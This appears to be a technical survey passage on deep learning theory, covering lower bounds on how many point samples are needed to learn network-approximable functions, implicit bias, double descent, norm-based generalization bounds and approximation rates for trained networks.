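The values of a polynomial at any $n$ different points determine its $n$ coefficients. For any other target $f$, interpolation at 21 Chebyshev points has a uniform error at most 3.9 times that of the best polynomial of degree 20, so knowing $f$ at those 21 points is nearly as good as knowing it everywhere.

The count also works for smooth functions of several variables. For functions on $[0,1]^d$ with $r$ bounded derivatives, polynomials with $n$ coefficients have the classical rate $r/d$ in $n$. The best methods that use $N$ point values have the same rate in $N$, as Grohs and Voigtlaender recall in *Proof of the Theory-to-Practice Gap in Deep Learning* (2021). With ten variables and 20 derivatives, both rates are 2, so halving the error takes about 1.4 times as many coefficients or point values.

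For Sobolev classes, which bound the derivatives in an average sense, the sample points can be chosen uniformly at random. *Nonlocal techniques for the analysis of deep ReLU neural network approximations* (2025) cites results showing that a least-squares fit with $m$ suitable functions is near-optimal for these classes, with high probability, when it uses on the order of $m\log m$ such points.

### A class defined by networks

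Grohs and Voigtlaender replace the assumption about derivatives with one about networks. Their class $K_a$ contains the continuous functions $f$ on $[0,1]^d$ with values between $-1$ and $1$ that satisfy the following condition. For every $n$, ReLU networks with at most $n$ nonzero parameters approximate $f$ with uniform error at most $n^{-a}$. The networks have at most $\ell$ layers, and no weight or bias exceeds a fixed multiple of $n^\tau$ in size. (The paper counts weight matrices as layers, so $\ell=3$ means two hidden layers.)

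By construction, the approximation rate on $K_a$ is at least $a$. The theorem gives the best rate in $N$ for uniform error, when $\ell$ is finite and at least 3:

$$\frac1d\cdot\frac{a}{a+\gamma},\qquad \gamma=\tau\ell+\lfloor \ell/2\rfloor .$$

This is below $1/d$ however large $a$ is. If $\ell$ may grow without limit as $n$ grows, the best rate is zero, so no method can guarantee an error that shrinks like a positive power of $1/N$. The theorem holds for any rule that turns the $N$ values into a function, even with unlimited computing time, and for both fixed and random points.

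If $d=10$, $a=2$, $\ell=3$ and the weights are bounded, then $\tau=0$ and $\gamma=1$, so the rate in $N$ is $\frac1{10}\cdot\frac23=\frac1{15}$. Halving the error takes $2^{1/2}$, or about 1.4, times as many parameters but $2^{15}=32{,}768$ times as many observations. With all constants set to 1, reaching an error of 0.0001 takes 100 parameters and $10^{60}$ observations.

The next table varies the assumptions, still with ten variables.

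| $a$ | Layers $\ell$ | Weights | Rate in $N$ | Parameters for half the error | Observations for half the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | bounded | 1/15 | 1.41 times | 32,768 times |
| 20 | 3 | bounded | 2/21 | 1.04 times | 1,448 times |
| 2 | 5 | bounded | 1/20 | 1.41 times | about a million times |
| 2 | 3 | up to order $n$ | 1/30 | 1.41 times | about a billion times |

Allowing more layers or larger weights adds functions to $K_a$, and a guarantee has to cover all of them. The lower two rows therefore don't imply that deeper networks, or networks with larger weights, learn a given function more slowly.

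### Bumps between the data points

The lower bound comes from functions that are zero at every observed input, like the parabolic arches that fool every rule for functions with a bounded second derivative. Here the fooling function is a bump around a point $y$:

$$b(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_{j=1}^{d}\max\{0,\,1-M|x_j-y_j|\}-(d-1)\Big).$$

Each term of the sum is a triangular hat in one coordinate, which three ReLU units can compute. If any coordinate of $x$ differs from that of $y$ by at least $1/M$, its hat is zero and the others add up to at most $d-1$, so $b(x)=0$. The bump is therefore zero outside a small cube around $y$. At $x=y$ all $d$ hats equal 1, so $b(y)=1$. The bump needs a second hidden layer for the outer ReLU, and Grohs and Voigtlaender leave open whether the theorem also holds for networks with one hidden layer.

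For example, we can cut the ten-dimensional cube into $3^{10}=59{,}049$ cells of side $1/3$ and put a bump $b$ with $M=6$ in the middle of one of them. A network with 31 hidden units and at most 92 nonzero parameters represents $b$ exactly. But 59,048 observations leave at least one cell with no data point inside it. If the bump is in that cell, $b$ and $-b$ are both zero at every data point, so any rule is wrong by at least 1 for one of them. Choosing the inputs adaptively doesn't help, since every observed value is zero.

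It takes only 17 bits to specify which cell contains the bump and whether it points up or down. But a point value shows only whether the bump is at that point. If we could observe averages of $f$ over regions of our choice, we could find the bump by repeatedly halving the set of possible cells. Grohs and Voigtlaender compare bits with point values more generally. If the depth grows no faster than a power of $\log n$ and the weights no faster than a power of $n$, each member of $K_a$ can be described in $q$ bits with an error of about $q^{-a}$, up to logarithms. Members of the class therefore take few bits to describe, but point values are a very inefficient way to identify them.

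To get the exact rate, we need the tallest bump of a given width that still belongs to $K_a$. Let its height be $h$, and let $n$ be the size at which networks first represent it exactly. Smaller networks can always output zero, with error $h$, so it is enough that $h\le n^{-a}$. The other limit is steepness. The bump has slope $hM$, and with bounded weights and three layers, a network with $n$ parameters reaches slopes of order $n$ by adding up many copies of the same unit. (In general the limit is of order $n^\gamma$.) Ignoring constants, both conditions hold with equality when

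$$n=M^{1/(a+\gamma)},\qquad h=M^{-a/(a+\gamma)} .$$

However the $N$ points are chosen, a grid with more than $N$ cells has a cell that contains none of them. A bump with $M$ of order $N^{1/d}$ can therefore be placed so that it is zero at every sample point. Its height is then of order $N^{-a/(d(a+\gamma))}$, which is the rate in the theorem.

An evenly spaced grid of data points achieves this rate. We can choose any network of a suitable size $n$ that comes within $n^{-a}$ of the data. At the grid points, the chosen network differs from a good approximation of $f$ by at most $2n^{-a}$. Between grid points, the difference can grow by at most the grid spacing $N^{-1/d}$ times a slope of order $n^\gamma$. These two errors balance at $n=N^{1/(d(a+\gamma))}$. In the worked case this is $N^{1/30}$, so doubling the size of the network requires about a billion times as many observations.

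The same calculation explains why the naive count works for smooth functions. A bump with $r$ bounded derivatives and width of order $1/M$ has height at most of order $M^{-r}$. For $r=20$ and $M=10$ that is $10^{-20}$, apart from constants, so missing a bump between the sample points causes very little error. In $K_2$, with three layers and bounded weights, the corresponding height is $10^{-2/3}$, or about 0.2.

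### Average errors

The bump in the example has height 1 but occupies only one of 59,049 cells, so its root-mean-square size is below $1/243$ when the inputs are evenly spread.

For root-mean-square error, Grohs and Voigtlaender prove that the best rate in $N$ on $K_a$ is at least $1/(2+2/a)$, whatever the number of variables, under the same growth limits on depth and weights as for the bits. As $a$ grows, this bound approaches $1/2$, the rate at which the average of $N$ random draws approaches its expected value. They show that, with high probability over uniformly random points, any two members of $K_a$ that agree at all the points are close on average, so it is enough to return any member that fits the data. The result doesn't provide an efficient way to find such a member.

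In the other direction, they prove that the rate is at most $\frac12+\frac{a}{a+\gamma}$, so it never exceeds $3/2$. Grohs and colleagues improve this bound and extend it to other averages. Let the error be the $p$-th root of the average of $|f-g|^p$, and let all weights be at most 1 in size. Then the best rate is at most

$$\frac1p+\frac1d\cdot\frac{a}{a+\lfloor \ell/2\rfloor}\;\le\;\frac1p+\frac1d .$$

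Their proof places a single bump at random. Suppose a cube around each of the $N$ data points extends $\frac14N^{-1/d}$ in each direction. The cubes fill at most a fraction $2^{-d}$ of the domain, so with ten variables a random location lies outside all of them with probability at least $1023/1024$. A bump of height $h$ centered at such a location, and as wide as the cubes, is zero at every data point. It covers a volume of order $1/N$, so it contributes an error of order $hN^{-1/p}$. The factor $N^{-1/p}$ gives the first term of the bound, and the height $h$ gives the second.

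In the worked case with $p=2$, the upper bound is $\frac12+\frac1{15}=\frac{17}{30}$ and the lower bound is $\frac13$. Halving the root-mean-square error therefore takes between 3.4 and 8 times as many observations in the long run. This is more than the 1.4 times given by the naive count, but far less than 32,768 times. Grohs and colleagues leave open whether their bound is the best possible.

### Maps between function spaces

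The input can be a function. For instance, a network might take a metal plate's whole temperature profile now and predict how hot the plate will be in an hour. Researchers call this *operator learning*. Each observation is typically a complete simulation or experiment. One architecture, the Deep Operator Network, reduces the input function to finitely many numbers and passes these to an ordinary network. Another, the Fourier neural operator, has layers that combine values from the whole input function.

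Grohs and colleagues extend their bound to both architectures, for classes defined like $K_a$. If the distribution of inputs varies in infinitely many independent directions, the best rate in $N$ is at most $1/p$, however large $a$ is. The best rate is zero for uniform error over a compact, convex, infinite-dimensional set of inputs.

The proof uses the result for finitely many variables. For every $d$, the class contains maps that depend on the input only through $d$ numbers, including the bumps in $d$ variables. The bound $\frac1p+\frac1d$ therefore applies for every $d$, and letting $d$ grow leaves $\frac1p$. For root-mean-square error ($p=2$), halving the error takes at least about four times as many simulations in the long run.

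Grohs and colleagues conclude that the accuracy of operator learning is limited by the information in finite data, not by what the networks can express. They suggest this may explain why the error in experiments falls at a clear rate as the number of samples grows, but rarely at the theoretical rate as the number of parameters grows. This explanation is a hypothesis, since imperfect training could also hide the approximation rate.

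### Recovering a network of known size

The results so far concern rates, so they don't say how many observations a particular accuracy requires. Berner, Grohs and Voigtlaender (2022), in *Learning ReLU networks to high uniform accuracy is intractable*, give explicit numbers for a simpler class. The target is now exactly a ReLU network with $\ell\ge3$ layers, $3d$ units in each hidden layer, and no weight or bias larger than $c$. To guarantee a uniform error of $1/1024$ for every such target, any method needs at least

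$$N\ge 2^d\,c^{\,d\ell}\,(3d)^{d(\ell-2)}$$

observations. This holds even if the method chooses its inputs adaptively, so active learning can't avoid it.

For $d=15$, $\ell=7$ and $c=2$, the network has 11,116 parameters, but the bound is about $10^{160}$ observations. This example is rather extreme, because a grid of $10^{160}$ points in 15 dimensions has a spacing of about $2\times10^{-11}$, and few applications involve features that fine. A milder case is more persuasive. With $d=10$, $\ell=3$ and $c=1$, the network has 1,291 parameters and the bound is $6\times10^{17}$ observations. A grid with that many points has a spacing of about $1/60$, so bumps that fit between the points need not be extremely narrow.

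The lower bound is weaker when the weights are restricted more tightly. Suppose the squares of the weights in each layer add up to at most 1, and so do the squares of the biases. For $d=10$ and $\ell=3$, the theorem then gives $N\ge(7680\,\varepsilon)^{-10}$ for error $\varepsilon$. At $\varepsilon=1/1024$ the right-hand side is less than one, so the bound is useless. Berner and colleagues acknowledge that under strong regularization the exponential growth in $d$ appears only at very small errors. They also prove upper bounds with the same dependence on $\varepsilon$, but the constants in the upper and lower bounds are far apart, and they expect neither bound to be optimal.

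The assumption that the target is a network holds when someone tries to copy a trained network by querying it, an application that Berner and colleagues mention. The theorem then limits how closely the copier can guarantee to match the original at every input. This limit does not apply to root-mean-square error, for which standard learning theory gives sample sizes that grow only polynomially with the size of the network.

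### What else we know about the target

These lower bounds concern the worst function in a class and assume we know only that $f$ belongs to that class. Grohs and Voigtlaender conclude that their results "disqualify deep learning based methods" where high uniform accuracy matters and we know only that networks approximate $f$ well. They suggest that classical methods such as finite elements might do better. But the theorem holds for every method that uses point values, including finite elements. A classical method can do better only if we know something else about $f$, such as its smoothness, and a method that uses networks may exploit that knowledge too.

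For the same reason, the theorem explains less of Adcock and Dexter's experiments than the paper's title suggests. Grohs and Voigtlaender present it as a proof of the gap those experiments revealed. But on the very smooth eight-dimensional target, the polynomial method was far more accurate than networks trained on the same data. The data were sufficient given the assumption of smoothness, so a shortage of information can't account for that difference.

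Several kinds of extra structure restore fast rates:

- **Few polynomial terms.** If $f$ is a combination of a small number of known polynomials, Berner and colleagues note that compressed sensing can recover it from a number of samples not much larger than the number of terms. One can then write the result as a network, with most of its weights fixed in advance.
- **Holomorphy.** Some maps between function spaces depend on their inputs so smoothly that they extend to complex inputs and remain differentiable there. For these, *A short tour of operator learning theory* (2026) gives a fast rate in the number of samples that is optimal up to logarithms. The networks again have handcrafted layers, and training adjusts only the last one.
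- **Tame geometry.** In classification, the target is often a region of the input space. *Fast approximation and learning of binary classification tasks in o-minimal structures* (2026) takes regions from a framework in logic that excludes infinitely oscillating boundaries, and bounds the error of ReLU networks fitted to $N$ samples.

Structure that helps approximation doesn't always help sampling. People often assume that $f$ is a composition of simple functions, each of which depends on at most $s$ variables. According to *An Introduction to Stochastic Deep Learning*, the approximation rate for Lipschitz compositions of this kind depends on $s$ instead of the full number of inputs. But the bump $b$ is such a composition, with $s=2$, because we can add up the hats two terms at a time. If we scale its height down to $1/M$, all its components have moderate slopes. So under this assumption alone,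 the uniform error still decreases at a rate of at most $1/d$ in the number of point values.

### Natural data

It is an open question whether typical targets are nearly as hard as the worst ones. Berner and colleagues tested ordinary training on targets that were themselves networks with random weights. They used 40 targets with one-dimensional inputs and 40 with three-dimensional inputs, sampled between 100 and 100,000 random data points, and trained 8,640 networks in total. The uniform error was clearly larger than the average errors, and in one dimension it seemed to level off as the data increased. In the hardest case with 100 points, the best training setup had a uniform error of 0.0027 and a root-mean-square error of 0.00039. Narrow spikes of the target between the data points caused the difference, as in the proof, but a factor of seven is very small compared with the worst-case bounds.

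For photographs, the uniform error covers every possible array of pixels, most of which look like noise. People usually judge an image classifier by its average error on the kind of pictures it will be used on. The bounds for average error are much weaker, and none of these theorems shows that the map from photographs to names contains hidden bumps. The theorems therefore give no reason to expect training on photographs to need an astronomical amount of data. They also don't explain why such training succeeds, since the positive results assume that we can find a suitable function that fits the data.

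The uniform error matters more when future inputs differ from the training data. Berner and colleagues also connect their result to adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a network fail. The resemblance is suggestive but limited, because the theorem relies on a target function constructed to make a given method fail, while an adversarial example is an input that makes a network fail on a target nobody constructed.

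## Where the questions have to be joined

In 2017 Zhang and colleagues assigned random labels to the photographs in a standard dataset and trained ordinary image classifiers on them, and the networks learned every label. Madhow and Wang (2026) describe this in *Deep lifts* as a problem for statistical learning theory, because the theory's bounds on the estimation error usually depend on the complexity of the whole network class.

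Suppose the class can produce every pattern of two labels on $2N$ points. We train on $N$ of them and test on the other $N$. Some network in the class gets every training label right and every test label wrong, so its two error rates differ by 1. Both rates estimate the same true error rate, so at least one is off by 1/2 or more. The largest gap $\omega$ between the error on the data and the true error is therefore at least 1/2 on average. With two labels, random guessing has an error of 1/2, so a bound that adds $\omega$ to the training error cannot guarantee doing better than guessing. Barron's estimation term, of order $(Wd/N)\log N$, likewise exceeds 1 once there are about as many parameters as data points.

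Yet the same architectures, trained the same way on the correct labels, predict well on new photographs. A bound that depends only on the architecture and the number of data points is the same in both cases.

### Implicit bias in least squares

When a network has more parameters than data points, many parameter settings usually fit the data equally well, and the training procedure determines which function we get. Theorists call the procedure's tendency to produce some of these functions rather than others *implicit bias*, because no term in the loss expresses it.

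The simplest case is a model that is linear in its parameters. Let row $i$ of a matrix $A$ contain the values of $n$ fixed features at $x_i$, with $n>N$, and suppose that $A\theta=y$ has solutions. Gradient descent with step size $\eta$ is

$$\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t-\eta A^{\top}(A\theta_t-y),\qquad \theta_0=0 .$$

Each step adds a combination of the rows of $A$, so $\theta_t$ always has the form $A^{\top}c$. For small enough steps it converges to a solution $\hat\theta=A^{\top}c$. Any other solution is $\hat\theta+u$ with $Au=0$, and

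$$u\cdot\hat\theta=u\cdot A^{\top}c=(Au)\cdot c=0,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \|\hat\theta+u\|^2=\|\hat\theta\|^2+\|u\|^2 .$$

Gradient descent from zero therefore ends at the solution of smallest norm.

How good that solution is depends on how we write the model. If we model $x^2$ as $ax+bx^2$ and observe only $f(1)=1$, every pair with $a+b=1$ fits, and gradient descent from zero ends at $a=b=\frac12$, which misses $x^2$ by up to $1/8$. If we instead write the same functions as $ax+10bx^2$, the smallest solution of $a+10b=1$ is $a=1/101$, $b=10/101$, and the maximum error drops to $1/404$. Both cases have the same data, the same set of functions, and zero approximation error.

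The argument carries over to very wide networks whose features hardly change during training. For other networks, the theory covers special cases. Zhao notes that the selected solution is sensitive to the parameterization, the loss and the optimizer's path.

### Random weights that fit the data

Madhow and Wang argue that the preference for simple functions need not come from the optimizer. They study a learner that draws the weights of a ReLU network of width $W$ and depth $L$ uniformly at random from all bounded settings that fit the data to within a small tolerance. Nobody could run this procedure in practice, but any preference for simple functions in it comes from the architecture.

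Their theorem assumes that a smaller network, of width $w$ and depth $\ell$, matches $f$ to within half the tolerance everywhere. Then, with high probability, the random network differs from $f$ by more than the tolerance on at most a fraction of order $w\ell WL/N$ of new inputs, up to logarithmic factors.

We compare volumes of parameter space. To embed the small network in the large one, we need to fix only the weights that enter its $w$ units in each layer, about $wWL$ in total. So good settings fill a fraction of about $e^{-cwWL}$ of the space, where $c$ depends on how precisely we must fix each weight. A setting that is wrong on a fraction $\varepsilon$ of inputs fits $N$ random points with probability at most $e^{-\varepsilon N}$. Once $\varepsilon N$ exceeds $cwWL$, good settings fill more volume than bad ones among those that fit. The factor $c$ can grow with $\ell$, because small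 changes to the weights of a deep network may have large effects.

For a small network of width 5 and depth 3 inside one of width 1,000 and depth 10, $w\ell WL$ is 150,000, while the large network has about nine million parameters. If we ignore constants and logarithms, 1.5 million examples reduce the error fraction to 10%.

The theorem also shows that random selection can give very different results from real training. A small network can compute any parity of $d$ bits, so a random network that fits the data learns parities from a number of examples that grows only polynomially with $d$. Gradient descent, however, fails in practice at around 30 bits. Training may therefore fail to find a good setting even when there are many.

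Madhow and Wang extend the result to data in which an adversary has changed $m$ labels. The random network must fit all the data, including the changed labels. If a fixed fraction of the labels is wrong, their bound is of order $W$ times that fraction. At width 1,000, one wrong label in a thousand makes the bound uninformative.

### Double descent

*Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) gives the textbook account, in which each amount of data has a best network size, as in Barron's bound, but notes that deep learning often uses larger networks than that. In 2019 Belkin and colleagues named the pattern *double descent*, in which the test error rises as the number of parameters approaches the number of data points and then falls again.

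Linear regression shows the pattern exactly. Suppose there are 200 features, all independent standard normal variables, and $f$ is a combination of them whose squared coefficients add up to 1. We observe $f$ without noise at $N=100$ random inputs and fit the first $n$ features by least squares, using the solution of smallest norm when $n>N$. Let $\delta$ be the sum of the squared coefficients of the omitted features, which is the approximation error. A formula that Belkin, Hsu and Xu derived in 2019 gives the expected mean-square error as

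$$\delta\Big(1+\frac{n}{N-n-1}\Big)\ \text{ for } n\le N-2,\qquad (1-\delta)\Big(1-\frac Nn\Big)+\delta\Big(1+\frac{N}{n-N-1}\Big)\ \text{ for } n\ge N+2 .$$

The omitted features act as noise, and the fractions with $N-n-1$ and $n-N-1$ in the denominator show how strongly the fit amplifies this noise. For $n>N$, the minimum-norm solution also keeps, on average, only a fraction $N/n$ of the squared length of the true coefficients.

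The next table compares a target that uses all features equally with one whose $j$-th squared coefficient is $1/(j(j+1))$, so that the first features matter most. (The last coefficient is slightly larger, to make the total 1.)

| Features used $n$ | Approximation error, equal | Total error, equal | Approximation error, ordered | Total error, ordered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.95 | 1.06 | 0.091 | 0.10 |
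| 49 | 0.76 | 1.49 | 0.020 | 0.04 |
| 98 | 0.51 | 50.5 | 0.010 | 1.00 |
| 102 | 0.49 | 49.5 | 0.010 | 1.00 |
| 111 | 0.45 | 4.95 | 0.009 | 0.20 |
| 150 | 0.25 | 1.01 | 0.007 | 0.35 |
| 200 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |

The approximation error falls steadily in both cases, so the peak comes entirely from estimation. The textbook advice is right for the ordered target, where 49 features are far better than any number above 100. For the equal target, the largest model is best. We can't tell from $n$ and $N$ alone which case applies. A penalty on the size of the coefficients also prevents the peak, because a heavy penalty pushes them all to zero, where the error is 1, and a well-chosen penalty does at least as well. So the size of the coefficients seems to matter more than their number.

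Extra parameters can help even without randomness. Mhaskar and Poggio (2018), in *An analysis of training and generalization errors in shallow and deep networks*, start from classical results on trigonometric polynomials, which are sums of sines and cosines. With as many coefficients as data points, we can match any data, but however we choose the points, there is a continuous function for which the matching polynomials don't converge uniformly. With about three times as many coefficients as evenly spaced points, some polynomial matches the data and has a uniform error at most three times the smallest possible for its degree. Other polynomials with the same number of coefficients also match the data but are far off between the points, so we still need a good rule for choosing among all the polynomials that match.

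Mhaskar and Poggio use the uniform error because the inputs to the later parts of a network change as the earlier parts change, so an error averaged over one fixed distribution can't be tracked from layer to layer. They say that the usual division of the error into three parts then no longer applies. The subtraction behind that division is still valid for any error measure, but the average loss on random data doesn't estimate the uniform error, so the usual way of bounding the estimation term fails.

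### One norm for approximation and estimation

One way to join the questions is to measure a network by the size of its weights instead of their number. Madhow and Wang give a version of Barron's class suited to this. A function belongs to it if it is an average of ReLU units,

$$f(x)=\mathbb E\big[a\,\mathrm{ReLU}(b\cdot x+c)\big],$$

under some distribution of $(a,b,c)$ for which $\mathbb E\big[|a|(\|b\|_1+|c|)\big]$ is finite. Here $\|b\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of the entries of $b$. The *Barron norm* $Q$ is the smallest value of this expectation over all such distributions. For example, $x^2=\int_0^1 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x-t)\,dt$ on $[0,1]$, which gives $Q\le\int_0^1 2(1+t)\,dt=3$.

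The norm controls the approximation error through Barron's sampling argument: some network with $W$ units has a mean-square error of order $Q^2/W$. It also limits how well a network can fit noise. Rescale the units so that $\|w_j\|_1+|b_j|=1$, and let the output weights satisfy $\sum_j|a_j|\le Q$. For random signs $\epsilon_i$,

$$\Big|\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\epsilon_i\,g(x_i)\Big|\le Q\,\max_{w,b}\Big|\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\epsilon_i\,\mathrm{ReLU}(w\cdot x_i+b)\Big| ,$$

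since a weighted sum of units can't match the signs better than $Q$ times the best single unit can. The right side is of order $Q/\sqrt N$ whatever the width, and standard theory turns this into an estimation term of order $Q^2/\sqrt N$ for the squared loss. The total is then of order $Q^2/W+Q^2/\sqrt N$, which never rises as the network grows. With a million observations, $Q=1$ and all constants set to 1, it is 0.013 for 85 units and 0.002 for 1,000. In Barron's bound, which counts parameters, 1,000 units were much worse than 85.

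Madhow and Wang obtain a sharper rate for this class. They show that their random networks, at a fixed width above $2d+3$ and a suitable depth, have a mean-square error of order $Q^2(W/N)^{(d+3)/(2d+3)}$ up to logarithmic factors. They note that the exponent matches a lower bound for noisy regression.

Jiao and colleagues review the corresponding theory for deep ReLU networks approximating functions with smoothness $\beta$, roughly the number of bounded derivatives. Their measure is the product of the layers' norms, and they allow any width as long as this product stays below a limit $B$. The approximation error is of order $B^{-\beta/(d+1)}$ and the estimation term is of order $B/\sqrt N$. Balancing the squared approximation error with the estimation term gives a mean-square error of order $N^{-\beta/(d+1+2\beta)}$, whereas the best possible rate is $N^{-2\beta/(2\beta+d)}$. For $d=10$ and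 $\beta=2$, halving the mean-square error takes about 181 times as much data according to the theorem, but only about 11 times as much at the best possible rate. Much of this gap may come from the proof, since Jiao and colleagues cite a result by Yang and Zhou that reaches the best rate, up to logarithms, with shallow networks when $\beta<(d+3)/2$.

Norms and parameter counts can rank networks in opposite orders. The ten-step squaring network needs far fewer parameters than a single hidden layer with the same error on $x^2$. But each unit that continues the sawtooth has incoming weights of $2$ and $-4$. If we measure a layer by the largest sum of absolute weights entering a unit, the product over the nine steps between hidden layers is at least $6^9$, about ten million. The shallow network's norm stays near 3. Under a theory based on layer norms, the deep network therefore gains little from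 having fewer parameters.

These theorems assume we find the best fit within the norm budget. Ordinary training doesn't impose a budget, but the weights may stay moderate anyway. Jiao and colleagues trained tanh networks with two hidden layers to solve a differential equation on a square, using Adam and no constraint on the norms. As the width increased from 16 to 512, the number of parameters grew 785-fold and the norm product only 3.8-fold, while the median relative error fell from 1.34% to 0.10%. This is only one smooth problem. They also point out that the theorems require a norm budget for the whole class of networks, not just the ones training produced.

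### Approximation rates for trained networks

A second approach keeps the approximation question but replaces the best setting of the weights with one that gradient descent reaches. Gentile and Welper (2022), in *Approximation results for Gradient Descent trained Shallow Neural Networks in 1d*, do this for

$$g_\theta(x)=\frac1{\sqrt W}\sum_{j=1}^W a_j\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x-\theta_j),\qquad -1\le x\le1 .$$

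The output weights $a_j$ are fixed random signs. Training moves only the breakpoints $\theta_j$, which start at random positions, and it takes infinitely small steps. The loss is the exact average squared error over the interval, as if there were unlimited data.

The earlier convergence proof for wide networks needed a positive lower bound on the eigenvalues of the matrix $K$, but no such bound exists with unlimited data. In the idealized version of this training, the error splits into waves, and the $k$-th wave shrinks at a rate proportional to $1/\omega_k^2$, where $\omega_k=\frac\pi4+\frac\pi2k$. The hundredth wave therefore takes about 4,500 times as long to shrink as the first. Gentile and Welper deal with this by assuming that $f$ has some smoothness $s$, which makes its high-frequency waves small. They show that the error stays about as smooth during training, so the slowly shrinking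 waves can't dominate it.

Their theorem covers $0<s<\frac12$ and gives a root-mean-square error of order

$$W^{-\frac s4\cdot\frac{1-s}{2-s}}$$

with high probability. Piecewise linear functions with $W$ evenly spaced breakpoints achieve $W^{-s}$. As $s$ approaches $\frac12$, the exponent for trained networks approaches $1/24$. Halving the error then takes about 17 million times as many units according to the theorem, and four times as many for the piecewise linear functions. For $x^2$ the comparison is even worse, because one hidden layer can approximate it at rate 2.

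Part of the loss comes from the method of proof, which keeps the breakpoints near their starting positions, so they can't gather where $f$ bends most. The fixed output weights account for more of it, since the network can only make a large coefficient by stacking many units at nearly the same breakpoint. *Approximation and Gradient Descent Training with Neural Networks* (Welper, 2024) reports that experiments gave better rates than the theorem but still worse ones than approximation theory allows, even with trained output weights. It also proves the same shallow rate for gradient descent with finite steps.

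Welper (2023), in *Approximation Results for Gradient Descent trained Neural Networks*, extends the approach to deep networks with inputs on a sphere. The proof assumes a bound on how fast the eigenvalues of the tangent kernel can fall. This bound is known for ReLU, but the theorem requires smoother activations, and for those Welper tests the bound only numerically. For a sphere in ten-dimensional space, even with the eigenvalue decay known for ReLU, the guaranteed exponent is at most about $1/112$, while the classical exponent approaches $1/20$.

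Random hidden weights do not by themselves cause these low rates. *Optimal Sobolev Approximation by Deterministic and Random Shallow Sigmoidal Networks* (2026) proves that if the hidden weights are drawn at a suitable scale and then fixed, combinations of the units achieve the full classical rate, apart from a logarithmic increase in the number of units. Its experiments in 2, 3 and 10 dimensions show slopes close to the predicted ones. Fitting only the output weights is a convex problem, so simple methods can find a good approximation, although the features don't adapt to the target.

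The results look much better when rates are stated in the number of samples $N$ instead of the number of parameters. *Minimax-Optimal Generalization Bounds for Smooth Deep Neural Networks* (2026) shows that gradient descent on smooth deep networks achieves the best possible rate in $N$, up to logarithms, for targets that are smooth relative to the network's tangent kernel. The width has to grow polynomially with $N$. The proof relies on the guarantees of a kernel method, so it doesn't show any benefit from features that change during training. *On the rate of convergence of an over-parametrized deep neural network* (2025) also compares training the network to running gradient descent on a linear approximation of it, and combines this comparison with approximation and generalization bounds in one proof.

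Jiao and colleagues describe a related method that doesn't require training to find the best fit. Let $\bar g$ be a network built by hand from an approximation theorem. Then

$$R(\tilde g)\le R(\bar g)+\big[\mathcal L(\tilde g)-\mathcal L(\bar g)\big]+2\omega ,$$

so the trained network $\tilde g$ only has to fit the data about as well as $\bar g$ does. They apply this to a weighted sum of many small networks that start at random and barely move. With enough of them, some start close to the parts of $\bar g$, and adjusting the output weights is again convex. The drawback is the number of small networks. For one input variable and $\beta=2$, the construction uses parts of width 72, so a single matrix between two hidden layers has 5,184 entries. Even if each entry had an even chance of starting close enough, a good match would take about $10^{1560}$ attempts.

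### Practical existence theorems

In a *practical existence theorem*, a particular architecture, a training problem and a number of samples together guarantee a small error. Adcock and colleagues prove one for functions of infinitely many variables, such as the solution of a differential equation as a function of all the coefficients that describe a porous material. They assume that the function $f$ extends smoothly to complex inputs and that the variables are, on average, ordered by importance. A number $p$ between 0 and 1 describes how quickly their importance falls, and a smaller $p$ means it falls faster.

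From $N$ random samples, solving the training problem gives a root-mean-square error of order

$$\Big(\frac{N}{\log^4N}\Big)^{\frac12-\frac1p},$$

with high probability. No method can do better than order $N^{1/2-1/p}$, even if it chooses its measurements adaptively and knows how important each variable is. For $p=\frac12$ the exponent is $-\frac32$, so apart from the logarithm, halving the error takes 1.6 times as many samples. The logarithm matters at realistic sizes, however. With natural logarithms, $N/\log^4N$ doesn't exceed 1 until $N$ reaches about 5,500, and each sample may require a costly simulation.

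The proof adapts a polynomial method to networks. Functions in this class have expansions in which relatively few polynomial terms matter, so compressed sensing can find those terms from random samples. Adcock and colleagues fix the hidden layers' weights so that these layers compute all the candidate polynomials almost exactly, and train only the output weights. The output is linear in these weights, so the training problem is nearly the same as the one for the polynomials, and the same guarantee applies to its solutions.

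Suppose we fix hidden layers that compute $x$ and the ten-step squaring network $p_{10}(x)$, and train only the coefficients in $c_0+c_1x+c_2p_{10}(x)$. Observations at $0$, $\frac12$ and $1$ determine the three coefficients. When the target is $x^2$, the fitted function is $p_{10}$ itself, with an error of $2.4\times10^{-7}$. But when the target is $|x-\frac12|$, the error stays at about $\frac1{16}$ or more however much data we collect, because no quadratic comes closer. Two ReLU units with trainable weights could represent that target exactly.

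Such networks do no better than the method they imitate because, up to a tiny error, they can only produce the polynomials built into them. Adcock and Dexter, who proved the first theorem of this kind in 2020, describe their network strategy as performing "as well as, but no better than" the best existing schemes. It also performs as badly as those schemes on functions with jumps. *Reconstruction of frequency-localized functions from pointwise samples* (2025) proves a similar theorem for functions whose frequencies lie in a limited band. In that theorem, the network imitates a least-squares fit, and its error bound is almost the same as the fit's, with one extra term.

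Adcock and colleagues regard these theorems as a benchmark. The theorems show that near-optimal training from limited data is possible, so it may also be possible to find flexible architectures that keep this guarantee. For fully trained networks, Adcock and colleagues expect current techniques to give a rate of $N^{-1/2}$ at best, however smooth the target is.

### Separate questions or one system

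Zhao (July 2026) calls approximation, optimization and generalization the backbone of the field. In his account, approximation theory still explains why layered, compositional functions can be tractable, optimization theory predicts how gradient descent behaves in some very wide networks, and generalization theory provides terms for discussing sample sizes and stability. But he treats the three as "an interlocking set of constraints" rather than independent modules.

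There is more reason to keep the questions separate than the random-label experiment may suggest, because each joint result still relies on an approximation theorem. Madhow and Wang need a small network that matches $f$, Jiao and colleagues need a hand-built network for comparison, and the proofs of practical existence theorems use layers that compute polynomials. Separating the questions also helps to find the source of a failure. In Adcock and Dexter's experiments on very smooth functions, for example, neither the network class nor the data could explain the poor accuracy.

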